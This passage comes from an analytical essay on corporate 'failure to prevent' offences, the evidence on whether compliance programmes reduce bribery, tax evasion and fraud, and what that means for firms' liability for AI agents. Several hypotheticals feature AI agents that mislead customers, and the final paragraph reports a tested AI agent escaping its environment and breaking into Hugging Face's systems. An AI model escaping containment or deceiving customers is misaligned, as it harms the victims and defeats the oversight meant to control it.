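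The difficulties in London Mining, which was not brought under section 7, can also defeat a section 7 case, because prosecutors must prove the bribe before the company has to defend its procedures. The lack of convictions also gives employees less reason to fear being caught by their company's monitoring.

### Has bribery fallen?

Cases show what was wrong at companies that got caught. To learn whether the Act changed other firms, researchers have to study companies that never went to court, and they can count those companies' policies much more easily than their bribes.

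In 2015 the government published a survey of 500 small and medium-sized British exporters. About two-thirds had heard of the Act or knew that a company could be liable for failing to prevent bribery, but fewer than half had procedures to prevent it. About nine in ten thought the Act had made no difference to their exports, which is reassuring because critics had warned that it would damage trade. The survey is much weaker evidence about bribery, because firms that had never paid bribes and firms that continued to pay them could both truthfully report that the Act had made no difference.

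According to the UK government's response, the House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2019 had to consider whether it had reduced corrupt conduct and whether DPAs had changed how companies prevent and investigate it. The committee's 35 conclusions and recommendations concentrated on implementation and enforcement. It heard from officials, lawyers and businesses, whose experience was useful for judging whether the law was clear, but they could not measure how much bribery occurred.

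Stefan Zeume looked for indirect evidence in *Bribes and Firm Value* (2017). He treated the Act as a natural experiment, because it should matter more to British companies that do business in very corrupt countries than to those that do not. When the Act passed, shares in the more exposed companies fell relative to the others. These companies then expanded more slowly in corrupt regions than similar firms from continental Europe.

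So investors expected the Act to cost these companies money, and the companies did change their behaviour. This is better evidence than a survey of policies, but the change has at least two explanations. Some companies may have lost business that they used to win with bribes, while others may never have paid bribes but left markets where they could not supervise their local agents. In theory, a firm that trusts its due-diligence defence has little reason to do less business. If honest firms did withdraw, they may have doubted that a court would accept their procedures and treated the offence more like strict liability. A firm that responded the same way to liability for an AI agent would take the agent off risky work instead of watching it more closely.

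Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky came closer to measuring bribery itself. In a 2018 study, they used surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam. Some managers saw a list of harmless activities, others saw the same list with a bribe added, and each said only how many applied. The difference between the two groups' averages shows roughly how many firms paid bribes without revealing which ones, so managers could safely be honest. After members of the international anti-bribery convention began a stricter round of reviewing each other's enforcement, companies from those countries paid fewer bribes relative to other companies.

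The study suggests that companies respond when they expect their governments to enforce the law. It does not isolate the effect of the British Act, so it cannot show whether compliance programmes reduce bribery.

### The American pause

The United States offers a test of that idea. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win or keep business. Because American courts apply *respondeat superior*, a company has no compliance defence, so the Act is harsher on paper than section 7.

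On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause enforcement while it rewrote its guidelines. The Act did not change, and Arnold & Porter's *President Trump Presses Pause on FCPA Enforcement* (2025) warned companies that bribery was still illegal and that compliance programmes still mattered. The new guidelines, issued in June 2025, directed prosecutors to prioritise cases involving drug cartels, national security or harm to American competitors, and to leave routine business practices alone.

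Enforcement then resumed on a narrower basis. In July 2026 an agricultural company agreed to pay $10 million and overhaul its compliance (Appel, *Ag company pays $10M and overhauls compliance under DOJ agreement*, 2026). In October a former sales manager at the aircraft maintenance firm BizJet pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America, more than 14 years after the company settled (Morrison Foerster, *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026*, 2026).

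Nephew (2026), in *A Year Later*, argues that the pause, staff cuts and the reversal of some sanctions have weakened American enforcement and the country's leadership against corruption. Nephew coordinated the State Department's anti-corruption work under President Biden, so he is informed but hardly neutral. Nobody can yet say whether American companies have paid more bribes, because bribes often take years to come to light. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so a company that paid a bribe in 2025 might be prosecuted under a different administration. European governments might also fill part of the gap. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that they intend to, despite the obstacles they face.

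The effect on a firm's calculation is easier to work out. In the main example from earlier sections, monitoring or a filter costs £150,000 and cuts the number of wrongs from five to three. Suppose prosecutors begin to pursue only some of the wrongs that come to light, while fines stay the same. Under strict liability, the firm can choose the filter. Under mixed liability, it can monitor and report at the same cost. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, it can monitor, and the court accepts its defence. The table leaves out compensation.

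| Share of discovered wrongs that prosecutors pursue | No oversight, any of the three designs | Filter under strict liability, or monitoring under mixed liability | Monitoring under failure to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | £500,000 | £450,000 | £150,000 |
| Half | £250,000 | £300,000 | £150,000 |
| One-fifth | £100,000 | £210,000 | £150,000 |

Under strict and mixed liability, oversight pays for a firm only if prosecutors pursue at least three-quarters of discovered wrongs. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, it pays if they pursue at least 30%. The threshold is lower because a full defence removes the whole fine, so even a fairly small risk of prosecution justifies spending money on the oversight needed to qualify for it. As before, this advantage disappears if courts accept paperwork as monitoring.

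A legislature could compensate for weaker enforcement by raising fines. Doubling them would restore the result in the first row if prosecutors pursued half of the discovered wrongs. But enforcement can change much faster than the law, as it did in America in February 2025, and a company that spends money on overseeing its AI agents has to guess how prosecutors will behave years later. The British record offers little guidance, since the SFO agreed no DPAs between July 2021 and May 2026.

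## What tax evasion and fraud enforcement shows

Britain's offences of failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion took effect on 30 September 2017. Prosecutors have since charged one company, and the offences have produced far fewer cases than the bribery offence. They are therefore a good test of whether a due-diligence defence changes what firms do when prosecutions are very rare.

### One charge in nine years

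HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, began publishing its corporate criminal offence case numbers in February 2020, after repeated freedom of information requests, in *Number of live Corporate Criminal Offences investigations* (2020). The number of live investigations has barely changed. It was 11 at the start of 2024, according to *Stable number of live corporate criminal offences investigations*, an update from the tax information service Ross Martin, and still 11 on 31 December 2025, according to Ross Martin's *Corporate criminal offences six monthly update*. By then HMRC was also reviewing 32 other possible cases, had rejected 126 and had secured one charge. Six months later it had 13 live investigations and dozens of possible cases under review, according to White (2026), *HMRC Investigating 13 Cos. For Failure To Prevent Tax Fraud*.

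HMRC rejected the 126 cases because it was satisfied with the explanations it received and did not establish that anyone had deliberately helped a taxpayer to evade tax. These cases therefore seem to have ended before a company's procedures could matter, so careful checks on staff would have protected a firm no better than a policy nobody read.

The law firm Hogan Lovells gives other reasons for the slow start. Prosecutors have to prove both the tax evasion and the criminal help before they can turn to the company's failure, and large firms can afford to fight. HMRC has also tended to recover money through civil procedures rather than prosecute. *The best spent money in Whitehall?*, by the campaign group TaxWatch, reports that in one recent year the authorities prosecuted more people for fishing offences than for tax fraud. However, the tax HMRC collected through criminal investigations rose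 by 39% to £2.1 billion.

The only company charged is Bennett Verby, an accountancy firm in Stockport. Prosecutors allege that it failed to prevent the facilitation of a fraud involving repayments of research and development tax credits. They also charged six individuals, including a former director of the firm, with offences such as cheating the public revenue and money laundering, according to Simmons & Simmons' *First prosecution for failure to prevent facilitation of tax evasion* (2025). The firm reportedly appeared at Manchester Crown Court on 7 August 2025. HSF Kramer's *From paper tiger to a real bite* gives a provisional trial date of 27 September 2027, almost ten years after the failure-to-prevent offences took effect.

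Lawyers saw the charge as a change of approach after years of criticism (Craggs and Sloane, 2025, *HMRC initiates first corporate prosecution under "failure to prevent" tax evasion laws*). Bennett Verby is not the well-known firm that many expected HMRC to pursue first. The trial may produce the first verdict on what counts as "reasonable" procedures against tax evasion, but juries give no reasons, so other firms will hear the arguments without learning which procedures mattered.

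A firm that looked only at this record would have little financial reason to monitor anyone. Suppose that the 44 or so possible cases HMRC has not rejected are all real wrongs, and that one has led to a charge. In the main example from earlier sections, a firm without oversight expected to pay £500,000 in fines if prosecutors pursued every wrong that came to light. If they pursue one in 44, it expects to pay about £11,000. Monitoring that costs £150,000 would then cost far more than the fines it could prevent, while £10,000 spent on policies and training certificates would still just pay for itself if a court would accept them. As enforcement weakens, monitoring therefore stops being worthwhile long before paperwork does. The live investigations may lead to more charges, and fines have no upper limit, so the expected fine could be higher than this estimate.

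### What firms told HMRC

Ross Martin reports that HMRC says the legislation was meant to change behaviour by pressing organisations to adopt procedures that reduce opportunities to help with tax evasion. HMRC does not regard the number of investigations as the only measure of success.

HMRC commissioned *Evaluation of corporate behaviour change in response to the corporate criminal offences* (2019), for which the polling company Ipsos MORI telephoned 1,002 companies and partnerships in August and September 2018, about a year after the offences began. It interviewed a senior manager or director responsible for tax compliance at each one.

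| | Firms with 1 to 9 staff | Firms with 250 or more staff | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the Criminal Finances Act | 24% | 58% | 25% |
| Had assessed the risk of people acting for them helping with tax evasion | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| Had some way to monitor and review their procedures | 21% | 58% | 23% |
| Had at least one relevant procedure | 47% | 93% | 55% |
| Had provided training or raised awareness in the past year | 7% | 27% | 8% |

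Only 27% of firms recognised the offences even after interviewers explained them, although the report's conclusion gives the figure as 34%. Before the offences took effect, a YouGov poll of more than 1,000 senior decision-makers found that 76% were unaware of them, according to Pinsent Masons' *Survey finds low levels of awareness of new 'failure to prevent'*. The surveys asked different people different questions, but there is no sign that awareness rose much in the first year.

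Of the firms that knew about the offences, 20% had changed something because of them, or about 5% of all firms. Among large firms that knew about the offences, 63% had made changes or planned to.

The Act does not fully explain why 93% of large firms had a relevant procedure. Among firms of all sizes that had not known about the offences, 45% had at least one such procedure. Firms check customers and run whistleblowing lines for many other reasons, including anti-money-laundering rules. When asked why they had introduced their procedures, 35% credited the Act at least in part and only 6% credited it entirely.

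The Act had the most influence on training and awareness work, and 61% of the firms that did this work attributed it at least partly to the Act. Training is cheap and easy to document, so it is also where firms are most likely to comply only on paper.

Two other answers come closer to measuring whether anything happened as a result. About 11% of firms had looked for cases in which their own people had helped with tax evasion, and these searches uncovered misconduct at only four firms in the sample. A risk assessment had led 2% of firms, or about one in twelve of those that had assessed the risk, to stop working with someone or stop offering a service. The second figure counts decisions that changed a firm's business. A company could similarly count how often a review led it to restrict an AI agent or switch it off.

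### Why the answers are hard to trust

Respondents may not want to tell the tax authority, HMRC, that they do nothing about tax evasion, even through a polling company that promises anonymity. Some also probably misunderstood a question. About 1% of all firms said they had used HMRC's web page to report their own failure to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion. Britain has more than a million companies, so this would mean over ten thousand reports, but HMRC had considered only about 170 possible cases by the end of 2025. If respondents did misunderstand this question, they may have misunderstood others.

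Firms also tend to judge their own procedures generously. In late 2018 another research company interviewed 300 wealth managers, 300 importers and 300 freight forwarders, which arrange the transport of goods, for HMRC's *Enablers and Facilitators of Tax Evasion* (2020). HMRC chose these trades because they might be at high risk. Among the wealth managers, 96% thought their procedures were proportionate to the risks they faced, but only 63% had carried out a risk assessment. Of those that hadn't, 95% were confident that theirs were proportionate. In longer interviews, freight forwarders and importers described their procedures as rigorous, but the procedures rarely went beyond document checks and internal audits.

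The freight forwarders' answers also show how a firm can notice a problem without acting on it. Almost half had come across import declarations that worried them, such as ones that misdescribed the goods. When asked about businesses that evade tax with inaccurate declarations, 85% said it was wrong and that they would tell HMRC. But few had reported such problems, and most often they told the client instead. Many assumed the errors were clerical. Employees who see an AI agent quote the wrong return to an investor could also assume it is a glitch and correct that message without checking how many other wrong messages the agent sent.

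The same study suggests that the threat of detection was weaker than the threat of punishment. In each trade, 81% to 86% of firms thought HMRC was likely to act against businesses that help with tax evasion, but only 51% of wealth managers and about two-thirds of firms in the other trades thought HMRC could identify such businesses.

Neither survey measured how much tax evasion firms had helped with, and both took place after the offences took effect. HMRC intended the first as a baseline, so it would need a later survey to measure change. Larger firms are also more likely to know the law, and they have more compliance staff with or without the Act, so comparing firms that know the law with firms that don't cannot isolate the Act's effect.

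Procedures may also have become outdated since 2018. Grant Thornton's *The corporate criminal offence* reports that many businesses have not reviewed or tested their procedures since the law took effect, and that others rely on their anti-bribery policies. Grant Thornton sells advice on this subject, so it has an interest in finding fault, but its complaint is plausible because no company has been convicted of the offence since 2017.

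### The fraud offence's first fifteen months

The offence of failing to prevent fraud has not yet been tested in court. In January 2026 the SFO was actively looking for its first case, according to Clifford Chance's *SFO taking a forceful but flexible approach to enforcement* (2026). Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) reports no publicised cases by August, and no charge appears to have followed by early December.

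It is too soon to call the offence a failure. It covers only frauds since 1 September 2025, and large fraud investigations take years. The collapse of the investment firm London Capital & Finance in 2019 cost £251 million, and in November 2026 the SFO charged eight people over it (*SFO charges eight over London Capital & Finance collapse*, 2026). At that pace, a fraud from the new offence's first month would lead to charges in about 2033. A company that reports itself might settle sooner, although Ultra Electronics waited more than eight years for its bribery settlement.

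The SFO's director, Nick Ephgrave, also retired in April 2026, halfway through a five-year term (RPC, *Financial Crime Time*, 2026). Under Ephgrave, the agency started 12 investigations and secured five convictions. Those numbers would be weak evidence of enforcement risk for a compliance officer asking a finance director for money to supervise AI agents.

Firms that depend on public contracts have another reason to prepare. Recent reforms widened the financial crime grounds for excluding companies from these contracts, according to A&O Shearman's *Major law reforms and shifting SFO guidance impacts corporate criminal enforcement*.

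The best starting point for measuring how firms respond is the Home Office's *Economic Crime Survey 2024*. Ipsos questioned 3,477 businesses between February and August 2024 and then held 38 longer interviews, according to its own account of the project, also titled *Economic Crime Survey 2024*. The survey covered businesses' anti-fraud processes more than a year before the offence took effect, so a repeat could show whether large firms have added more of them than small ones. But it also set out to measure what fraud costs businesses, whereas the new offence covers frauds meant to benefit a company or its clients. A firm that tightened its payment checks to protect itself from thieves could look better prepared without having done anything about an AI agent that misleads its customers.

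### Leaving out small firms

Unlike the tax and bribery offences, the fraud offence covers only large companies. By staff numbers alone, this excludes nearly every firm in the country. In HMRC's 2018 survey, weighted to match the business population, 98% of firms had fewer than 50 staff and about 0.4% had 250 or more.

The tax offences give some idea of what covering small firms would achieve. Three-quarters of the smallest firms had not heard of the Act. Among firms with 10 to 49 staff that knew of it, 45% found a lack of time and resources an obstacle to putting procedures in place. These findings support excluding small firms, because covering them would burden those that knew of the law and do little to change the behaviour of the rest.

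However, among firms that had procedures, 45% of those with 10 to 49 staff credited the Act, compared with an average of 35%. HMRC concluded in its evaluation that the offences had, to some extent, encouraged firms that would not normally take formal steps to begin doing so. Large companies already had auditors, compliance departments and often regulators, so the law may have added less to what they were doing.

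Some of what small firms added may have been a downloaded document. Ross Martin offers an anti-tax-evasion policy template and says HMRC expects every company to have such a policy as part of its defence. A template may be reasonable for a family firm with little risk, but it would do nothing to stop an AI agent from lying.

The staff threshold suits AI agents particularly badly. A company with 300 staff, £50 million in turnover and £10 million in assets counts as large because it passes the tests for staff and turnover. If it replaces 100 sales and support staff with AI agents and keeps the same turnover, it passes only one test and the fraud offence no longer applies to it. Its customers then deal with software that acts with less human supervision, and the company has lost a legal reason to supervise it.

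Ministers could lower the threshold, or Parliament could add a test based on how many customers a company's automated systems deal with. The second option would cover small firms whose agents deal with many customers, without covering the local builder. Neither change would cover the investor example, where nobody committed the underlying fraud.

### Deterrence or documents

One explanation of this record is that large firms respond to guidance and the fear of prosecution even before any cases are brought. They have the most to lose from a conviction, and they hire lawyers who read new laws closely. HMRC had not charged anyone under the Act by the time of the 2018 survey, yet 55% of the large firms that knew about the Act and had assessed their risks said they did the assessment at least partly because of it. Stefan Zeume's study of the Bribery Act also supports this explanation, since investors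 lowered their valuations of exposed companies when Parliament passed the law.

The other explanation is that firms mostly produced documents. This would account for the Act's stronger influence on training, and for wealth managers who were sure of their procedures but had not assessed any risk. It also fits firms' financial incentives, since prosecutions are so rare.

The evidence on activity in large firms supports the first explanation, but it does not show that the activity stopped anyone from helping with tax evasion. The few figures that come close to measuring results are small. Enforcement may also matter more than the law's supporters hope. International Tax Review's *MNEs renew focus on CCO risks as HMRC steps up investigations* describes tax directors returning to the rules as the number of cases under review rose. If firms pay attention mainly when investigations increase, they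 may have paid little attention in between to the procedures they adopted in 2017.

HMRC could repeat its survey to find out whether the offences change how firms act or only lead them to write policies and train staff. It could ask how many clients each firm had turned away, how many agents it had dropped and how many transactions it had stopped. If the offences work, these numbers should have risen in firms that know about them.

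For fraud, researchers could compare companies just above the size threshold with those just below it, before and after September 2025. Customer complaints would be the best measure, because a company that monitors well will find more fraud and could look worse on its own records. If the offence changes behaviour, complaints should fall among the larger companies relative to the smaller ones. Researchers would have to leave out companies that had shrunk to escape the offence.

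Researchers could also test firms directly by posing as a client who asks an adviser for help hiding income, or as a hesitant investor to see whether a company's AI agent starts to exaggerate. They could hold the same conversation with hundreds of companies' AI agents in an afternoon and compare the share of false answers on each side of the threshold. Firms could not improve their results on this measure just by writing a policy document.

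## Whether courts and prosecutors can tell real oversight from paperwork

Researchers can test a company's AI agent by talking to it, but a court considering a due-diligence defence has to judge the company's oversight years later, mostly from documents the company wrote. The court also knows that the oversight failed at least once. Prosecutors have the same difficulty when they decide how much to reduce a penalty.

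### Two kinds of mistake

A court can accept a sham programme or reject a sound one. Both mistakes weaken a firm's reason to monitor, but rejecting a sound programme weakens it more. Under a failure-to-prevent offence in the main example, a firm whose defence fails pays £900,000 in total if it monitored and £510,000 if it only bought paperwork, because monitoring exposes more wrongs.

| How often courts accept real monitoring | Average cost of monitoring | Paperwork is cheaper if courts accept it more than |
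|---|---|---|
| Always | £150,000 | 72% of the time |
| 9 times in 10 | £225,000 | 57% |
| 8 times in 10 | £300,000 | 42% |
| 7 times in 10 | £375,000 | 27% |
| 6 times in 10 | £450,000 | 12% |

If courts reject ten more sound programmes in every hundred, they must also reject fifteen more shams in every hundred to keep monitoring as attractive as before. A court that simply rejected both kinds more often would therefore push firms towards paperwork.

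### Why shams are hard to spot

Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that the signs of a good compliance programme are easy to copy. A firm that profits from breaking the law can publish a code of conduct, open a hotline and run annual training without changing anything else. Krawiec also thinks courts treat the lack of a programme so harshly that even well-run firms have to spend more on compliance than they need to.

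Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, compares compliance with insurance. A company buys just enough to shift the blame for a crime from itself to the employee who committed it, because spending less leaves it exposed and spending more gains it nothing. People tend to take less care of things they have insured, and Laufer expects companies to take less care to prevent crime once they have paid for compliance.

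Junior staff then carry more of the risk. The American sentencing guidelines judge a company largely by whether its senior people took part in the crime, so a company under investigation benefits from presenting the crime as the work of one "wayward" employee. Laufer describes company lawyers helping prosecutors build the case against that person. With an AI agent, that person might be a reviewer who approved 300 messages an hour because the company had set that pace.

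Senior managers may encourage a crime without ordering it. After price-fixing cases against electrical equipment makers in the early 1960s, Senator Estes Kefauver complained that top executives "take great pains to make certain that they have no 'knowledge'" of such crimes. Laufer also cites a survey covering 1,694 large and medium-sized American firms, in which 27% of respondents said their organisation knowingly broke the law at least sometimes. Only 37% of employees felt comfortable reporting misconduct. Meanwhile, more than 90% of the Fortune 500 had an ethics code.

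Even a good compliance programme may not prevent misconduct. Arlen and Kornhauser point out that a company can undo good training by forgiving its best salespeople when they break the rules, or by giving staff so many tasks that they have no time to think. People also feel less guilt when they share a decision with others. A team may jointly approve an AI agent's sales script that none of its members would have approved alone.

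### What happened at firms that had programmes

Krawiec found only three large studies that tested the assumption that programmes with the recommended features reliably reduce wrongdoing, and none supported it. Courts would need better evidence for that assumption before rewarding firms for the features alone.

M. Cash Mathews compared the conduct codes of 485 American corporations with the actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980 and found little relationship between the two. Companies whose codes required employees to sign statements of compliance, or mentioned the company's reputation, tended to have more violations. McKendall and Wagner studied environmental violations at 80 industrial companies in *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality* (1997). Serious violations were more common in less profitable industries, and a company's ethical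 climate mattered only in combination with other factors.

The study that follows the sentencing guidelines most closely was published in 2002 by Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers. They compared companies' ethics programmes with their violations of federal workplace safety law over time, measuring every feature the guidelines recommended except the appointment of a particular person to run the programme. The programmes had no effect on the overall number of violations. Companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated violations, the kinds managers are most likely to know about. McKendall and her colleagues suspected that some companies were using their programmes to hide management's part in deliberate violations or to reduce the penalty for them.

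The violations may instead have led to the programmes, since a company that inspectors keep catching has more reason to buy one. All three studies also counted only the violations that the authorities detected. Even so, the studies suggest that the features on a court's checklist do not separate law-abiding companies from the rest.

Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about their compliance with competition and consumer law. They concluded that most had put compliance systems in place only partially and half-heartedly, though businesses that had faced enforcement action had done more. In a later analysis of the same survey, formal systems were associated with somewhat better management of compliance, but managers' commitment and the firm's resources also mattered. The businesses reported on themselves, so the results probably make the systems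 look better than they were.

The most useful study for designing oversight is about workplace diversity. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly combined a survey of more than 800 American employers with federal data on their workforces from 1971 to 1999. According to Krawiec's account, diversity training did not generally put more women and minorities into management, and it tended to reduce women's chances. Employers did better when they made a committee or a member of staff responsible for results, particularly if they were government contractors with legal duties to meet. The researchers could measure success without relying on employers' own accounts of it because every employer in the study had to report its workforce to the government each year. No equivalent figures exist for the number of customers a company misleads.

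### What judges accepted in harassment cases

American employment law provides the best record of judges assessing programmes. Since 1998, an employer has had a defence when a supervisor harasses an employee without its knowledge. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures.

In *Idusuyi v. Tennessee Department of Children's Services* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled for an employer that had an anti-harassment policy, a complaint procedure the employee had not used, and a two-hour training session. In *Molnar v. Booth* (2000), another appeals court held that an employer could never show reasonable care, because its policy covered discrimination but not sexual harassment specifically. The judges relied heavily on what each employer had written down, though the employers may have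 treated their staff differently.

Lauren Edelman and colleagues examined 116 earlier cases in which employers relied on their complaint procedures. In 91% of them, the court indicated that a well-designed procedure would protect the employer, and in 36 cases the procedure did protect the employer. Edelman also found that courts were becoming more willing to defer to employers' procedures. Yet Krawiec cites surveys in which only 2% to 15% of harassment victims had used such a procedure. Many feared retaliation or expected that nobody would believe them, so courts may be crediting procedures that employees don't trust.

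### Eleven firms in thirty years

At first sight, American criminal judges make the opposite mistake. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, a report for the US Sentencing Commission, counted 4,946 organisations that federal courts sentenced between the fiscal years 1992 and 2021. Only 11 received a lower fine for having an effective compliance programme, which is about one in 200 of the roughly 2,250 organisations whose fines judges calculated under the sentencing guidelines.

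The figures have hardly changed since. No organisation received the reduction in fiscal 2024, according to the Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors Applied to Determine Fines Imposed on Sentenced Organizations*. One of 36 did in fiscal 2025, according to its *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*.

These numbers do not show that judges reject good programmes, because almost 90% of the sentenced organisations had no programme, and 70% had fewer than 50 employees. A firm can also lose the reduction, with some exceptions, if it delayed reporting the crime or if senior people took part. In 58% of the cases where judges used the fine rules, someone with authority had been involved in the crime or tolerated it. Prosecutors also tend to settle with companies that have good programmes, or not to charge them, so these companies never reach a judge.

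Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of a programme may contribute to criminal prosecutions. This is possible, but small firms rarely have formal programmes, whether or not they break the law. The Commission would need to know how many law-abiding firms of the same size had one.

Other companies can learn very little from the 11 whose programmes were found effective. Six had fewer than 50 employees, seven had received a higher score because someone with authority took part in the crime or tolerated it, and none had reported itself. The Commission could not explain why the programmes were effective, because the reports judges receive before sentencing do not describe them in full. After more than thirty years of the guidelines, a compliance officer therefore has almost no examples of how much monitoring of an AI agent would satisfy a judge.

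### Italy's compliance models

Italy has had a compliance defence longer than Britain. Under Legislative Decree 231 of 2001, a company is liable for certain crimes that its people commit in its interest or to its advantage. If a senior person committed the crime, the company can escape liability by proving that it had adopted and effectively used an organisational "model" suited to preventing such crimes. An independent body must have supervised the model properly, and the offender must have evaded it by fraud. Judges can reduce the fine if the company adopts a suitable model before its trial begins.

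Acquittals on this ground have been rare. The best known, of the construction group Impregilo, took roughly twenty years. In the early 2000s, its chairman and chief executive changed figures that staff had prepared for press releases and gave the market false information about the group's finances. A Milan court acquitted the company in 2009 because it had a good compliance model and the two men had evaded it, and an appeal court agreed in 2012.

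Italy's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, then set the acquittal aside. It said that ignoring a procedure was not the same as evading it by fraud. It also criticised a model that let the two most senior people issue a statement without giving the supervisory body a chance to object. After further hearings in Milan, the same court confirmed the acquittal in a judgment published in 2022. It stressed that a crime does not by itself prove that a model was inadequate, and that judges should assess the model as it would have looked before the crime.

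In this case, experienced judges who had the full file disagreed on the simple question of whether anyone could stop the chairman from changing a number. The later judgment protects companies from being judged in hindsight, but the earlier one was more useful for oversight because it identified a missing control. A company whose AI agent drafts announcements could apply the earlier judgment by giving someone outside senior management the power to record an objection before publication.

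Despite Italy's long experience with compliance models, it is still unclear whether they prevent crime. A company can still reduce its fine by adopting a model after it is caught, so some may reasonably wait until then.

### Why firms rarely test their programmes

Courts could judge compliance programmes more accurately if companies knew whether their own worked. Hui Chen, who was the US Justice Department's first compliance expert, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School argued in 2018 that most do not. In a survey they cited, 70% of firms tried to measure how well their programmes worked, but only a third of those, or fewer than a quarter of all firms, were confident that they were using the right measures. Many firms just count the employees who have completed a course.

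Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell made a similar criticism in 2020, in an article on testing compliance. Testing is often not difficult. A firm could train half its sales offices this year and the other half next year, and compare complaints between the two groups. But if the firm finds no difference, it has created a document that a prosecutor could use to show it knew its programme was failing.

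Laufer (2017), in *The Missing Account of Progressive Corporate Criminal Law*, thinks the authorities are partly to blame. He describes a "compliance game" in which companies spend money on compliance and regulators accept the spending, but neither insists on measuring whether it prevents crime. Consultants and lawyers profit, and everyone can point to something they have done. His explanation also fits firms' response to Britain's tax offences, since they added training more readily than they made changes that would lose them business.

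### The questions prosecutors now ask

Most of the sceptics' criticism dates from 1999 to 2005, and defenders of compliance credit can reply that assessment has improved since. In *The Effective Answer to Corporate Misconduct*, Lytton and Swenson (2002) were already defending rewards for firms with compliance programmes. In 2004 the Sentencing Commission raised its standards, for example by requiring training for senior people and a culture that encourages obeying the law. The Justice Department has since set up a unit that includes former compliance lawyers.

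The department published its own guidance for prosecutors in 2017 and has updated it several times. Prosecutors first ask whether the company designed its compliance programme well, whether it applies the programme "earnestly and in good faith", and whether the programme works in practice. They may then ask more detailed questions, such as how the company found the misconduct, why earlier checks missed it and what has changed. They also compare the data and technology that compliance staff have with what the rest of the business uses. A company that runs AI sales agents for a million customers but gives its compliance team only spreadsheets to work with would struggle with that comparison.

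In September 2024 the department added questions about AI. Prosecutors now ask whether a company has considered how AI could affect its ability to obey the criminal law, and who is accountable for its use. They also ask whether the company checks that its systems work as intended, what standard of human decision-making it compares them with, and how quickly it can detect and correct a decision that conflicts with its values. A company can answer the question about accountability with a policy document, but to answer the one about speed it needs a record of an actual fault, showing when it began and when somebody fixed it.

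The SFO updated its guidance on evaluating compliance programmes in November 2025. Its prosecutors look at the programme as it was at the time of the offence when they consider the due-diligence defence, and at its current state when they choose between a prosecution and a DPA.

Even with better questions, prosecutors may misjudge a company's oversight. In 2012 the Justice Department decided not to charge the bank Morgan Stanley after one of its managing directors, Garth Peterson, evaded its controls to enrich himself and a Chinese official. The department noted that the bank had trained Peterson on the bribery law seven times and reminded him about it at least 35 times. It also cited real checks, such as audits and reviews of transactions, so the decision may well have been right. But the training evidently did not deter Peterson, and other companies could conclude that prosecutors value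 records of frequent training.

Prosecutors sometimes require a company to pay for a monitor, an independent expert who works inside it for a few years and reports to the prosecutors. A monitor can read files and interview staff, so they have a much better chance than a judge of telling real oversight from paperwork. But a monitor arrives after the crime and assesses the company's new programme. In 2025 the Justice Department also limited its use of monitors and ended several appointments early. Judges more often order a company to set up a programme, as they did in 18 of 110 cases in fiscal 2025, according to the Sentencing Commission's *Organizations Section*.

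Boeing's 2021 settlement shows the risk of leaving a company to report on itself. Prosecutors had accused it of deceiving the aviation regulator about the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed. Boeing promised to strengthen its compliance programme and to report on its progress, without an independent monitor. In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to end, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department had not found Boeing in breach during three years of reports, but four months after the accident it concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to put an adequate programme in place. Boeing disputed this.

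### Which mistake is more common

The evidence suggests that courts and prosecutors credit sham programmes more often than they reject sound ones. Judges in harassment cases often accepted the existence of a procedure as proof of care. Some companies also settle with the Justice Department again after promising to reform. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of the department's major corporate settlements involved companies that had settled before. Repeat settlements are weaker evidence, because a bank with 200,000 employees will probably employ some criminals however good its programme is.

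Sound programmes that a court rejected are much harder to find. The strongest candidate is Impregilo's, which was sound if the final judgment, in the company's favour, was right. In Britain, the only jury to consider the bribery defence convicted Skansen, whose main written safeguard was a policy posted on the wall. Prosecutors did recognise paperwork passing for oversight at Ultra Electronics, where staff had filled in a bid form months late, but the investigation took years and the company helped with it.

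However, wrongful rejections may be hidden, because a company that doubts a court will believe it usually settles, and nobody finds out whether its defence would have succeeded. Its lawyers' pessimism affects its decisions as much as a real rejection would. If they put a genuine defence's chance of success at 60%, paperwork would be slightly cheaper than monitoring in the main example, even if the court accepted only one sham in eight.

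Eastman (2010), in *Revising the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines to Eliminate the Focus on Compliance Programs*, proposes no longer basing sentence reductions on compliance programmes. Krawiec would keep a reward but give it only to firms that can show their systems uncovered misconduct and led them to punish those responsible. Such evidence is much harder to fake than a training record. A company using an AI agent could show which false statements it found, which customers it told and when it switched the agent off. However, a company whose monitoring had prevented many wrongs but missed the one that reached court would get no reward.

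## Whether oversight of AI agents is easier to prove, and what that does to each design

Courts have trouble telling a real compliance programme from a sham, partly because they cannot watch what employees did or have them do it again. With an AI agent, software can record every action, and an expert can run a copy of the agent under similar conditions. The due-diligence defence and mixed liability both depend on courts recognising real oversight, so reliable records and tests would benefit these two designs most.

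### What an outsider can check

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions over several days. Investigators of a human fraud rarely have such a detailed account.

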